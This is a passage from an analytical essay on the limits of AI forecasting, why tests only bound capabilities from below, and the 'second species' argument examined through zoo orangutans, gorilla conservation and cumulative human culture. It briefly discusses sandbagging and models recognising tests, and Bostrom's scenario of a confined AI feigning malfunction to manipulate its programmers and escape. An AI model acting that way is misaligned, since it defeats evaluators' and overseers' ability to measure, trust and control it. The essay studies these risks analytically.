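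Fortnow's record supports Patrick's view. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from being able to fill in and verify the proofs in one of his papers. In Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (January 2025), he expected systems that could check well-written proofs in the "near future". By November 2026 AI was finding the proofs, and in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he admitted that he had failed to imagine this and had given up predicting what AI would prove next. He made an exception for P versus NP, which he thinks needs techniques that AI won't invent by itself. His past errors are a good reason to doubt his timing, but they don't remove the obstacles he describes. Aaronson's forecast is hard to score because "not far" doesn't give a date.

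### Why tests give a lower bound

A forecast of an AI system's test score can eventually be checked, but the score may not show what the system can do, because failure is weaker evidence than success. Writing a working program proves that a system can write that program. If the system fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the request badly, withheld a tool it needed or stopped too soon. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" raised one language model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from about 18 to about 79 per cent. Anyone who had tested the model only without those words would have badly underestimated it.

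Rare successes are easy to miss. If a system solves a problem in 2 per cent of its attempts, a tester has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing a success in ten attempts, and a 13 per cent chance of seeing none in a hundred. But an operator who runs 10,000 copies of the system would expect about 200 of them to succeed.

A system might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In the limitations section of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic says its models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes. Successes can also mislead if the answers were in the training data or the system cheated the scoring. But testers can usually check a success for these problems, whereas they can't inspect an ability that never appeared.

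An argument that a system is safe because it cannot yet do much harm needs an upper bound on the system's abilities, but tests supply only a lower bound. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined a case of this kind for METR. Anthropic had concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. It had reported a "very low" risk in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of their training or the safeguards around them. They did not think that Anthropic's report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence,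 and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Some of this uncertainty comes from how little the reviewers could see. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release. It ran a few of its own tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

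Even with more access, expert evaluators could not say for certain whether a model had passed a threshold set by its own developer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR found that much of the most important evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain how to combine it. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best tests could no longer help much because the models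 had reached the top of them.

### The next system and the ceiling

A person can be wrong about the next AI system and right about the limits of AI, or the reverse. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match 40 years after his prediction, but that delay doesn't tell us whether perfect play would be rated in the 3800s. Someone else might think the limit is enormously high and still expect machines to need another century to pass human level.

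Most of the failed forecasts misjudged when machines would match what people could already do, not where the limit of intelligence lies. Teenagers win gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad every year, so everyone in 2022 knew that some mind could do it, just as they knew that it was possible to drive a car or read a scan. When machines would do these things depended on engineering, money and regulation as much as on intelligence. Only results beyond what any human had achieved, such as the proofs of 2026, raise the lower bound on the limit of intelligence.

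Forecasting records provide some indirect evidence about whether people can judge the limits of intelligence. Predicting whether an AI would win an Olympiad medal should be comparatively easy, because the target was known, humans had already reached it and the date was only three years away. The best forecasters still gave the correct outcome a 2.3 per cent chance. Their estimates of abilities that no mind has yet shown deserve even less confidence. But people can also learn about limits without forecasting. A proof that P and NP differ would establish a limit on what any computer could do quickly in the worst case, even if everyone had forecast the proof poorly.

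## What the captivity of animals is meant to show

People who worry about AI usually look to other animals to understand what happens to a less intelligent party when a more intelligent one has its own aims, since chess ratings and forecasting records are little help with that question. People decide how much forest gorillas have, for example, even though gorillas are physically much stronger.

### The second species argument

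Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out the premises in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), where "x-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. With one of their premises divided in two, the argument runs like this:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans have better cognitive abilities.
2. So if another "species" appears with better cognitive abilities than humans have, humans will lose control over the future.
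3. If that happens, the future will lose most of its value.
4. AI will become that species.

Dominance here means that when people and animals want the same land, people usually get it. Critics who credit culture with human success reject the first premise. Even if it is true, the second premise goes further, because it generalizes from the history of one species on one planet. The third premise is a claim about values. A future outside human control could still be good if whoever controlled it wanted good things, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to expect otherwise.

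Bostrom's version, from a 2015 TED talk, begins with how small the difference between minds may be. He compares Kanzi, an ape who had learned about 200 word-symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. He argues that their last common ancestor lived only about 250,000 generations ago, too recently for evolution to have built complicated new machinery since. He concludes that fairly minor changes must have taken humans from broken branches to intercontinental missiles, and that another change in the machinery of thought might matter as much.

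Bostrom then asks why chimpanzees and Neanderthals never flicked humanity's off switch. They had reasons to, and humans do have such a switch, as he showed by miming strangulation. He answers that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would do this better. But chimpanzees never tried to switch humanity off and presumably never had the idea. They didn't lose a contest of planning, so we can't infer from their case how such a contest would go.

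Russell's gorilla problem begins with the ancestors of modern gorillas, who "created (accidentally, to be sure)" the lineage that led to humans (quoted in Hemphill's *Human Compatible*, a review of Russell's 2019 book of the same name). Those ancestors were also ours, and no ape chose the outcome. Humans who built a machine able to outsmart them would not be doing so by accident, as the Taipei Times (2024) points out. Russell asks about autonomy as well as supremacy, so gorillas would still have the problem even if their population grew.

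Russell uses chimpanzees to answer Kelly's objection that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's standard humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. But chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. Their advantage on one dimension has not protected them, though the example doesn't show which dimensions matter for control or whether humans might stay ahead of AI on those.

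Ngo's version, in *AGI safety from first principles*, adds conditions about what the machines would want. His conclusion that they would gain control depends on their being much more intelligent than humans, acting as autonomous agents with large-scale goals, and having goals that conflict with human ones. In the conclusion, he explains that he is most confident that people will build such intelligent systems and least confident that the systems will be agents with large-scale goals. Human success depended on a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as on intelligence. Evolution gave that drive to gorillas too, so comparing the two species cannot show what an intelligent system without it would do.

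Carlsmith turns the argument into advice for humans, who still have a choice, by saying that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. His essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024) reduces the argument to one premise, that advanced AIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary". Carlsmith offers it only as an intuition. The premise already includes AIs' greater power, so accepting it skips the disputed step from intelligence to power.

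### How a zoo holds an orangutan

None of these versions explains how a more intelligent party keeps control from day to day. Newspapers covered one case in detail, that of Ken Allen, a Bornean orangutan born at the San Diego Zoo in 1971. He grew to 245 pounds and could have crushed a person, a zoo spokeswoman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Orangutan Checks Out From Quarters at Zoo--Again*. His keepers rarely had to match his strength because they relied on barriers. To design a barrier, they had to estimate how high he could climb, how far he could reach and what he feared.

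In June 1985 the zoo moved him to a new open enclosure with high walls and a moat seven feet wide. He got out five days later. Los Angeles Times' *Ape Keepers Go Undercover to Stem Escapes* (1985) and later reports in the same newspaper describe what followed:

| Date | What Ken Allen did | What the zoo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 1985 | Got out, probably by climbing the wall | Raised the wall by four feet |
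| 24 July 1985 | Climbed out by another route and threw rocks at a neighbouring orangutan | Smoothed the wall, deepened the moat, strung an electric wire and sent in keepers dressed as tourists |
| August 1985 | Climbed up between the walls of the moat until he touched the wire, then went back down | Shut him in a room under the exhibit while staff looked for a solution |
| April 1987 | Crossed the moat after a clogged pump had let it dry out | Locked him in for a few days to inspect and modify the enclosure |

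The newspaper counted the 1987 escape as his fourth, since he had got out three times in the summer of 1985.

The zoo used disguises because staff thought Ken Allen was too clever to try to escape near anyone in uniform. One Friday in August, a keeper named Fernando Covarrubias dressed as a visitor and began watching from behind some rocks at 10 a.m. At 3:45 p.m., Ken Allen put his hands against the outer wall of the moat and his feet against the inner wall, and inched up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Keeper Uses Gorilla Tactics to Nab an Ape Escape Artist*. Until then, his keepers had not known how he got out. The zoo also hired rock climbers to look for escape routes, Newsweek (2016) reports. They insisted there was no way out, and he then found one, according to San Diego Zoo's *Ken Allen, Escape Artist Extraordinaire*.

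The wall was only part of what kept him captive. The zoo supplied his food, chose which orangutans he lived with and decided when he could go outside. North American zoos also jointly plan which of their orangutans will breed. When he climbed out, he was still inside the zoo, and in 1987 guards with firearms and vets with tranquilliser guns caught up with him within 15 minutes. He also had nowhere better to go. One keeper remarked that he knew no more about Borneo than anyone else in San Diego, since he had grown up in the zoo.

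His escapes stopped after the zoo spent $45,000 on the enclosure, according to Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Zoo's Beloved Escape-Artist Ape Dies*. By then the zoo had removed every fingerhold and toehold, according to California Sun's *The orangutan who couldn't be contained*. Meanwhile, a 100-pound female named Kumang had learned to use sticks to neutralise the current in the electric fence. Los Angeles Times' *Orangutan Enjoys Brief Taste of Freedom* reports that in November 1988 she escaped for the fourth time, climbing over a rock wall, and was free for 20 minutes.

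*Orangutans, Resistance and the Zoo*, an account written from the animals' side, describes a similar contest over large windows. The orangutans threw rocks at the glass, which cost $900 a pane. The zoo offered them a banana for each stone they didn't throw, but they kept throwing, so a contractor dug up the ground to remove the rocks. The orangutans then tore ceramic insulators off the wall and threw those.

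Stories about clever apes tend to become more impressive as they are retold. In August 1985, the Los Angeles Times reported that Ken Allen had found a crowbar left by workers and that his mate, Vickie, had used it to try to pry open a window. In the 1987 report, she smashed the window. In his 2000 obituary, the tool was a branch, and witnesses said he had taught her how to use it. Accounts of his motives also differ. The zoo recalls that he enjoyed the challenge and went back willingly, but in 1987 he was "nervous and agitated", and staff had to chase him by shouting and waving their arms.

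Even in the cautious version of the story, the keepers succeeded because no escape damaged their ability to respond, not because they foresaw what he would do. After each escape, they knew more about him and improved his enclosure, having lost only some time and money.

Humans would start out as the keepers of an AI, although people who apply such cases to AI usually imagine humans as the captives. This makes the case worrying for a different reason, because keepers far more intelligent than their captive repeatedly misjudged him, leaving him a crowbar and letting the moat dry out. Bostrom expects similar failures if people try to confine a superintelligent system. Human hackers regularly find bugs in secure software, and the system might pretend to malfunction so that its programmers would open it up and give it a chance to manipulate them. Repairing the wall after each escape works only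 if the keepers can count on getting the captive back.

### Gorillas whose survival depends on policy

Wild gorillas choose their own food and company, and in that sense nobody controls them the way the zoo controlled Ken Allen. But they cannot control whether people clear their forest or shoot them.

Mountain gorillas live only in the Virunga Mountains, on the borders of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Rwanda and Uganda, and in the forest in and around Uganda's Bwindi Impenetrable National Park. The Virunga population fell to 242 in 1981. It recovered to about 480 in 2010 and 604 in the next census, according to CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018). Virunga National Park's *A recent survey shows continued growth* reports 459 in the Bwindi forest, for a total of 1,063.

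That total combines counts from 2015 and 2018. A new census of the Bwindi population began in May 2025 (IGCP, *Landmark census of great apes in Bwindi, Uganda launched*, 2025). A Ugandan wildlife official said the preliminary data showed growth, but researchers were still analysing samples and had no final figure (Xinhua, *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts*, 1 October 2026). Guschanski warns in *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild* that the published numbers may not be accurate. Still, counting errors alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 242 to 604 in the Virungas.

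Human decisions caused both the danger to mountain gorillas and their recovery. People cleared forest for farms and killed gorillas. *Incredibly rare mountain gorilla twins born in Virunga* (Bittel, 2026) reports that armed people killed the mother of Mafuko, a female who gave birth to twins in Virunga National Park around the start of 2026. Other people set up parks, enforced the law and treated sick gorillas. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) describes an assessment by more than 60 experts for the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). They gave mountain gorillas a recovery score of 25 per cent and concluded that the gains could quickly reverse without continued protection.

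The same experts assessed Grauer's gorillas, which belong to the same species as mountain gorillas and live in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Their numbers have fallen by roughly 60 per cent in about 20 years, to fewer than 7,000. There is no known difference in intelligence between the two groups, so the gap between them and humans is the same. Their fates differ because of war, mining, money and the quality of protection. The gap in intelligence may explain why humans decide what happens to gorillas, but not which decisions they make.

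People also do much of the harm without hostility. Those living around Bwindi enter the forest to cut firewood and medicinal trees, and ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out* (2026) describes a project to grow these trees outside the park instead. Gorillas also catch diseases from human visitors. Similarly, in one of Bostrom's examples, a machine turns the planet into a computer because it needs the space to solve a hard mathematical problem, not out of hostility.

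Protection, in turn, depends partly on what gorillas are worth to people. Tourists pay to see them, and the fees fund protection and are shared with neighbouring communities. But visitors can also make the gorillas ill, and an assessment presented in October found gaps in the enforcement of visitor rules in Uganda and Rwanda, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). The gorillas cannot negotiate better terms or complain when people break the rules.

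### What a captive can understand

What these animals fail to grasp illustrates the claim about an unseen ceiling. Ken Allen seems to have understood walls, uniforms and, after one shock, electric wire. Presumably he had no idea of a budget or a breeding plan. He could get past a wall, but an institution he couldn't picture kept rebuilding it. A gorilla in Bwindi may know its part of the forest very well, but it cannot know that the law protects it or that the IUCN moved the gorilla's subspecies from "critically endangered" to "endangered" in 2018. If a superintelligence is as far above humans as humans are above apes, people might be just as unable to picture how it controlled them, or even to notice that it did.

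Captive animals are weaker evidence for this than they seem, though nobody can rule it out. Zookeepers are ordinary people, so an animal can fail to understand what keeps it captive even when nobody involved has intelligence near the upper limit.

Failing to understand an institution is also different from being unable to resist it. Uganda made Bwindi a national park in 1991 and evicted the Batwa, an Indigenous people who had lived in the forest. The Batwa were as intelligent as the officials and understood what was happening, but they still lost their home. Their understanding did give them options no gorilla has. They sued the government, and in 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled that the state owed them redress.

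Humans have the general idea of an institution that manages others for its own purposes, because they have built many. If a machine controlled humans through something similar, they would be more like a child who knows the rules of chess but cannot follow an adult's plan than like a captive gorilla.

### Preparing for a loss of control

The best reply to the animal comparison is that humans can think about losing control before it happens. The gorilla's ancestors could not have worried about humans. As Carlsmith notes, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can influence the systems they build. Ngo uses an analogy from Russell to show how much this foresight matters. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within the next century, people might doubt the message or the aliens' hostility, but they should still work hard to make the arrival go well.

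Bostrom also wants people to work out a solution in advance, as far as they can, and is fairly optimistic that one exists. Because he thinks a superintelligent system would eventually escape any enclosure, he wants it to learn what people value and be motivated to act on it, so that it would remain safe after escaping. This requires people to shape the system's aims before it has any power, which no captive animal has ever been able to do with humans.

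But people can prepare for the wrong thing. Ken Allen, the orangutan, waited for the uniformed keepers to leave, but this precaution failed because he did not know that keepers could change their clothes. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to be charming and gracious when they need to be, and thinks they may have reasons to appear more human than they are. Someone who watched only for openly hostile machines could similarly fail to recognize a dangerous one that seemed friendly.

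People can make some preparations without guessing the machine's plan, such as not relying on a system so heavily that turning it off would do too much harm. Bostrom asks where the off switch to the internet is. The internet would be hard to turn off because its users have become dependent on it, even though it does not resist them. The Batwa's case suggests that acting early also matters, since a court ruling 30 years after an eviction is a poor substitute for stopping it. An animal that could foresee captivity would do best to act before anyone had built the fence, and humans still have that chance with superintelligent machines.

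### Relations other than conflict

Carlsmith uses the second species argument himself but regrets that it presents a new kind of mind mainly as a threat or a competitor, when meeting one could also be a cause for wonder and care. He describes the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*, in which the filmmaker Craig Foster visits an octopus every day in a kelp forest off South Africa. She is wary at first, then reaches out to touch his hand, and later rides on it. Foster could safely be gentle with her because he had little to fear from her.

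Carlsmith pairs this with *Grizzly Man*, a documentary about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among bears in Alaska. Treadwell loved the bears and refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures and wrong to forget that they were wild. He wants people to bring the same sense of fellowship to AI while remembering that it could be dangerous.

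Biology also offers other models. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* discusses Bostrom's fable of sparrows who want to raise an owl as their servant, a plan that seems unlikely to end well for them. The essay accepts that AI might turn out like the owl but points to mutualism, in which both species benefit, and treats choosing between such analogies as a question of how likely each one is. An analogy can't establish those probabilities and can only keep people from assuming that conflict is inevitable.

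A friendlier relationship may still leave the weaker party without control. Mountain gorillas and the people around Bwindi arguably both benefit from tourism, but people set all the terms. The orangutan Ken Allen had a fan club, the Orang Gang, whose members visited him every day and kept a vigil outside his enclosure when he was dying of lymphoma in 2000. The zoo's staff decided to euthanize him to spare him further suffering. These people were by all accounts devoted to him, but he had no say in where he lived.

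## Whether intelligence explains human control over other animals

Ken Allen's keepers used electric wire, water pumps and tranquilliser guns to contain him, and probably none of the keepers could have made any of these from raw materials. They were more intelligent than he was, but they also relied on inventions that other people had made over thousands of years. The second species argument rests on the premise that humans dominate other animals mainly because of their better cognitive abilities. If human control instead depends mostly on inherited knowledge and tools, an AI system could be more intelligent than any person and still be far from taking control.

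### Intelligent animals without power

Among other animals, intelligence and dominance don't go together in any obvious way. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to dominate them in any sense. Chimpanzees have never controlled mice. These pairs are weak counterexamples, because dominance here means getting your way when wants conflict, and elephants and moths rarely want the same thing. Leopards are a stronger counterexample, because they kill chimpanzees in some African forests, although few people would call leopards the more intelligent species. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens did about as well as great apes on a broad set of tests, and neither controls the other.

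AI Impacts also mentions calculators, which are better than people at arithmetic but have not gained any power. Anyone who claims that "cognitive abilities" bring control therefore has to specify which ones.

Among animals, humans have nearly all the control over other species. If each increase in intelligence brought a little more control, elephants should also have some control over less intelligent species. Intelligence might still explain human control if it brings control only above a level that no other animal has reached. But that explanation is based on a single case, and humans differ from other animals in many other ways, including language, free hands and large cooperative groups.

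### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested whether humans simply have more general intelligence than apes. If they do, young children should beat apes by about the same margin on every kind of task. If humans instead have a special talent for learning from and communicating with each other, and acquire most of their other abilities through it, children too young for school should be no better than apes at tasks involving objects but much better at social tasks.

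The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees at African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, spread over several days. In the physical tasks, they had to keep track of a hidden reward as it moved, compare quantities or reach something with a stick. In the social tasks, they had to follow a person's gaze, work out what someone was trying to do, or solve a problem after watching a demonstration. The average scores were as follows:

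| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding attention and goals | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Tomasello and Moll (2010) conclude that the difference between humans and apes is not just "more cerebral horsepower". They also report no sign in the data of a general intelligence factor, a single ability that would make the same individuals do well on every kind of task.

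Two tasks had a large effect on these averages. The children tied with the chimpanzees on causality only because of the stick task, which gave each participant a single trial. On that task 74 per cent of the chimpanzees succeeded, and 23 per cent of the children. The children did better on the other three causality tasks. Without the stick task, the children's physical score would be about 73 per cent and the chimpanzees' about 67. Without the social learning task, which had three trials, the children's social score would be just under 70 per cent and the chimpanzees' just under 50. The children's advantage would still be larger on the social tasks than on the physical ones, but the difference would be smaller. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, with other minds as one example.

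The test conditions may also have favoured the children. In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) object that humans tested both groups, so only the children faced their own species, and that the children had a parent beside them while the apes were alone. This would matter most in the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues replied that the children were shyer than the apes, that shyness did not predict social scores, and that the one study to compare human and ape demonstrators had found no difference. New Hampshire Public Radio describes a broader complaint from the psychologists Leavens, Bard and Hopkins that in research comparing apes with children, the children have had years of practice with human gestures and most of the apes have not.

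In their reply, Herrmann and colleagues also explained that apes are skilled social learners but often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, while children more often copy the exact method they see. The chimpanzees' 10 per cent therefore partly reflects this preference. But it may matter a great deal, because a learner who copies exactly can acquire a technique without understanding why it works.

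The experiment is better evidence about where the human advantage begins than about how large it becomes. Human adults are also far better than chimpanzees at physical problems, which Herrmann and colleagues think is largely because adults have spent years learning from other people. Social skill alone isn't enough to put a species in control either. Dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks, though worse on physical ones, yet humans control nearly every part of a pet dog's life.

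### Explorers who starved where others lived well

Cumulative culture is the knowledge and tools that build up over generations because people learn from one another. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that this culture is the main reason humans have spread across the world. They say no individual is nearly intelligent enough to work out alone how to survive in even one habitat. Part of their evidence comes from stranded European explorers.

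In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed to the Canadian Arctic with two ships, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, as Boyd recounts in *Culture*. The Netsilik, an Inuit people whose name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", had lived in the area for almost a thousand years.

Boyd and colleagues describe what a Netsilik hunter had to know to catch a seal in winter. He looked for a breathing hole under snow deep enough to muffle his footsteps, and smelled it to check that a seal still used it. He felt the shape of the hole with a curved piece of antler to plan his harpoon thrust. Then he covered most of the opening, tied a bit of down over the rest and waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. Someone also had to make the harpoon, the line and clothes warm enough for the wait.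 In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen came to the island where the Netsilik lived and learned from them how to hunt seals, make skin clothing and manage dog sleds. He and his crew survived two winters there.

Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia but became stranded at Cooper's Creek on the way back. They couldn't fish or hunt, and lived on fish from local people and on nardoo, a fern the local people ate, according to *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich's (2016) lecture on his book of the same name. Both men died. Their companion John King survived because he made contact with local people, Kay (2018) writes in a review of the book.

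These cases are not controlled comparisons. Franklin had 129 men to feed, while the Netsilik lived in small groups and Amundsen had a crew of six. Writers also have a reason to choose expeditions that ended badly. The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better case because they were not newcomers to their environment. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years afterwards, the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows. They remembered these tools but could not work out how to make them, even though nearby streams had plenty of fish and their population was falling. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once and their numbers grew. Nothing suggests that their intelligence had changed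 when they lost the tools or when they regained them.

Reasoning for yourself can sometimes be harmful. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People make it safe by soaking and toasting it for a long time. Someone might reasonably decide to stop once the root no longer tasted bitter, and still suffer serious harm over the years from cyanide in amounts too small to taste.

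### Larger populations and more complex tools

If people get most of their technology from others, the number of people they can learn from might determine how much technology they have. Henrich built a mathematical model of this to explain why tools in Tasmania became simpler after rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia. In the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most of the copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, through luck or experiment. The highest skill in the population then changes in each generation by

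change = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how much the copies vary, and N is the number of learners. Suppose that α is seven times β. A population of 100 then loses about 1.8β of skill per generation, while a population of 1,000 gains about 0.5β. The break-even point is about 616 people. In this model a society can lose a technology without anyone becoming less intelligent, simply because there are too few people to produce an occasional copy better than the original.

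Evidence from real societies is mixed on whether larger populations have more complex tools. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared ten groups of Pacific islanders and found that smaller populations had fewer and simpler tools for fishing and gathering seafood. Two earlier tests found no such relationship, but they used groups on continents, where nobody had measured contact between neighbouring groups. Collard and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, later found the relationship among small-scale farmers and herders. Read (2012), in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, examined data from Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania and rejected the hypothesis. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* calls the hypothesis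 "highly debated" and notes that it may hold better for food-producing societies than for hunter-gatherers. Better tools can also feed more people, so a correlation alone doesn't show which came first.

The models have critics too. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that Henrich's model mostly held up under different assumptions about how skill varies and whom people copy, but a later model based on it did not. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population matters much less if the models use a different definition of complexity.

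This dispute is mostly about the effect of population size, and the broader case for cumulative culture doesn't depend on it. The Polar Inuit, for example, lost their kayaks because the people who knew how to build them died, whatever the general relationship between population size and tools.

### The abilities that culture requires

A gorilla that grew up in a Netsilik camp would never learn to sew a parka. Amundsen's teachers could help him only because he already had the ability to follow what they were doing and remember it. Defenders of the second species argument can therefore accept everything above about culture and reply that intelligence made the culture possible.

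Steven Pinker, one of the psychologists who doubt the danger from AI, has a theory of human evolution that supports this reply. *The cognitive niche* argues that reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more useful. For example, people can use language to trade what they know, which makes both language and knowledge more valuable. Pinker describes Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon who had smoked an armadillo's burrow but kept digging for the animal in the wrong places. One of them tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the hole and twirled it while the others listened with their ears to the ground. They dug where they heard the knot and found the armadillo the first time. The hunters had inherited some of this skill and improvised the rest.

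Pinker's theory also explains how reasoning leads to dominance. Animals evolve defences such as speed, armour or poison over many generations, while people can invent a new trap in an afternoon. Early humans probably drove many large animals to extinction when they first entered a region, long before anyone had cities or science. If Pinker is right, humans came to dominate because they could change their methods faster than other animals could respond. Humans are much harder to surprise in this way than mammoths were, because they can also change their defences quickly, but a machine might change its methods faster still.

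Boyd and colleagues agree that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, but they don't think this is enough to explain human success. Both sides could accept that a species needs a certain amount of intelligence before culture can accumulate, and that the accumulated culture then provides most of its power.

Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, simulated a related threshold. Simulated foragers had to learn which mushrooms were safe, either only by eating them or by also learning from each other. When the foragers could notice very few of a mushroom's features, learning from others helped little, because the others knew almost nothing. When they could notice nearly all the features, they needed less help. Social learning was most useful in between. Taylor-Davies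 suggests that humans remain in this middle range, despite their large brains, because their culture keeps making the world more complicated. The simulation does not include tools that improve over generations, so it only shows how such a threshold could arise.

Ngo's example of one modern human sent back to the stone age helps separate intelligence from what it has accumulated. The traveller would have roughly the same kind of brain as the people there, but would also know that germs cause disease and that steel exists. Even so, the traveller probably couldn't build a microscope or a furnace, and would need help to find food. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* compares a stone-age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean.

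According to AI Impacts, intelligence makes little difference even among people who share a society, since geniuses today live much like everyone else. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between Alice and Bob. How comfortably people live is a poor measure of how much they control, and the differences in intelligence among humans are small compared with the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A second threshold might exist beyond the human range, where nobody could have observed it.

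### Gaps without a single scale

A threshold of intelligence only makes sense if minds can have more or less intelligence, and some critics deny that they can. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Nobody has evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is poor at many other things. Kelly thinks all minds involve trade-offs of this kind, so a mind that does everything will never do each thing as well as a specialist.

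The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) proposed in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that any program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. If so, there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and a capable mind has to be a bundle of "idiot savants". He also thought that people who fear AI are projecting the dominance struggles of primates onto machines that have no such motives.

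Developments since 2015 count against the strong version of this law. Companies have used broadly similar training methods to build single systems that translate, write programs and prove theorems, and these often beat earlier specialised programs. Tooby's law also provides less protection than it seems to, because by his own account, adding specialists to a bundle expands what it can do and shrinks the areas where it is stupid. A large enough bundle could therefore surpass humans at most things.

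Kelly's comparison to physical strength has a similar problem. He correctly says that machines as a class can beat any person at running, lifting and cutting, but no one machine can beat an average person at everything. Yet cranes, lorries and looms together replaced most human muscle in industry. A collection of AI systems could likewise take over the work of running a country without any one of them being better than humans at everything.

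Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, agree with Kelly that intelligence isn't a single quantity. But *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the book's website, argues that there is still a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

This is a good reply to the claim that large gaps in intelligence are impossible without a scale. We don't need a scale to compare two minds if one is better at everything that matters in a particular contest. When each is better at some things, the contest determines how much each ability counts. A squirrel's memory for acorns, for example, counts for little in a dispute over a forest. But the website's example of human achievement is the moon landing, which hundreds of thousands of people achieved using centuries of physics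 and engineering. Much of the gap the website describes is therefore between a species with cumulative culture and one without it.

### Machines that inherit human culture

One implication of the cultural explanation for AI is that a system as intelligent as one person should, on its own, be no more powerful than Alice. AI Impacts illustrates how little power that is with the phrase "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." Even a system somewhat more intelligent than any human would be much less powerful than a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann.

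Unlike Alice, AI systems begin with much of the culture that people took thousands of years to accumulate, because developers train them on a large part of what humans have written. AI Impacts guesses that they will be better than humans at extracting information from this culture and at coordinating with each other. Some knowledge is harder to get from text. For example, a factory's owner benefits from what its builders knew, even if nobody wrote it down. AI systems might acquire such knowledge by working in factories, as people do.

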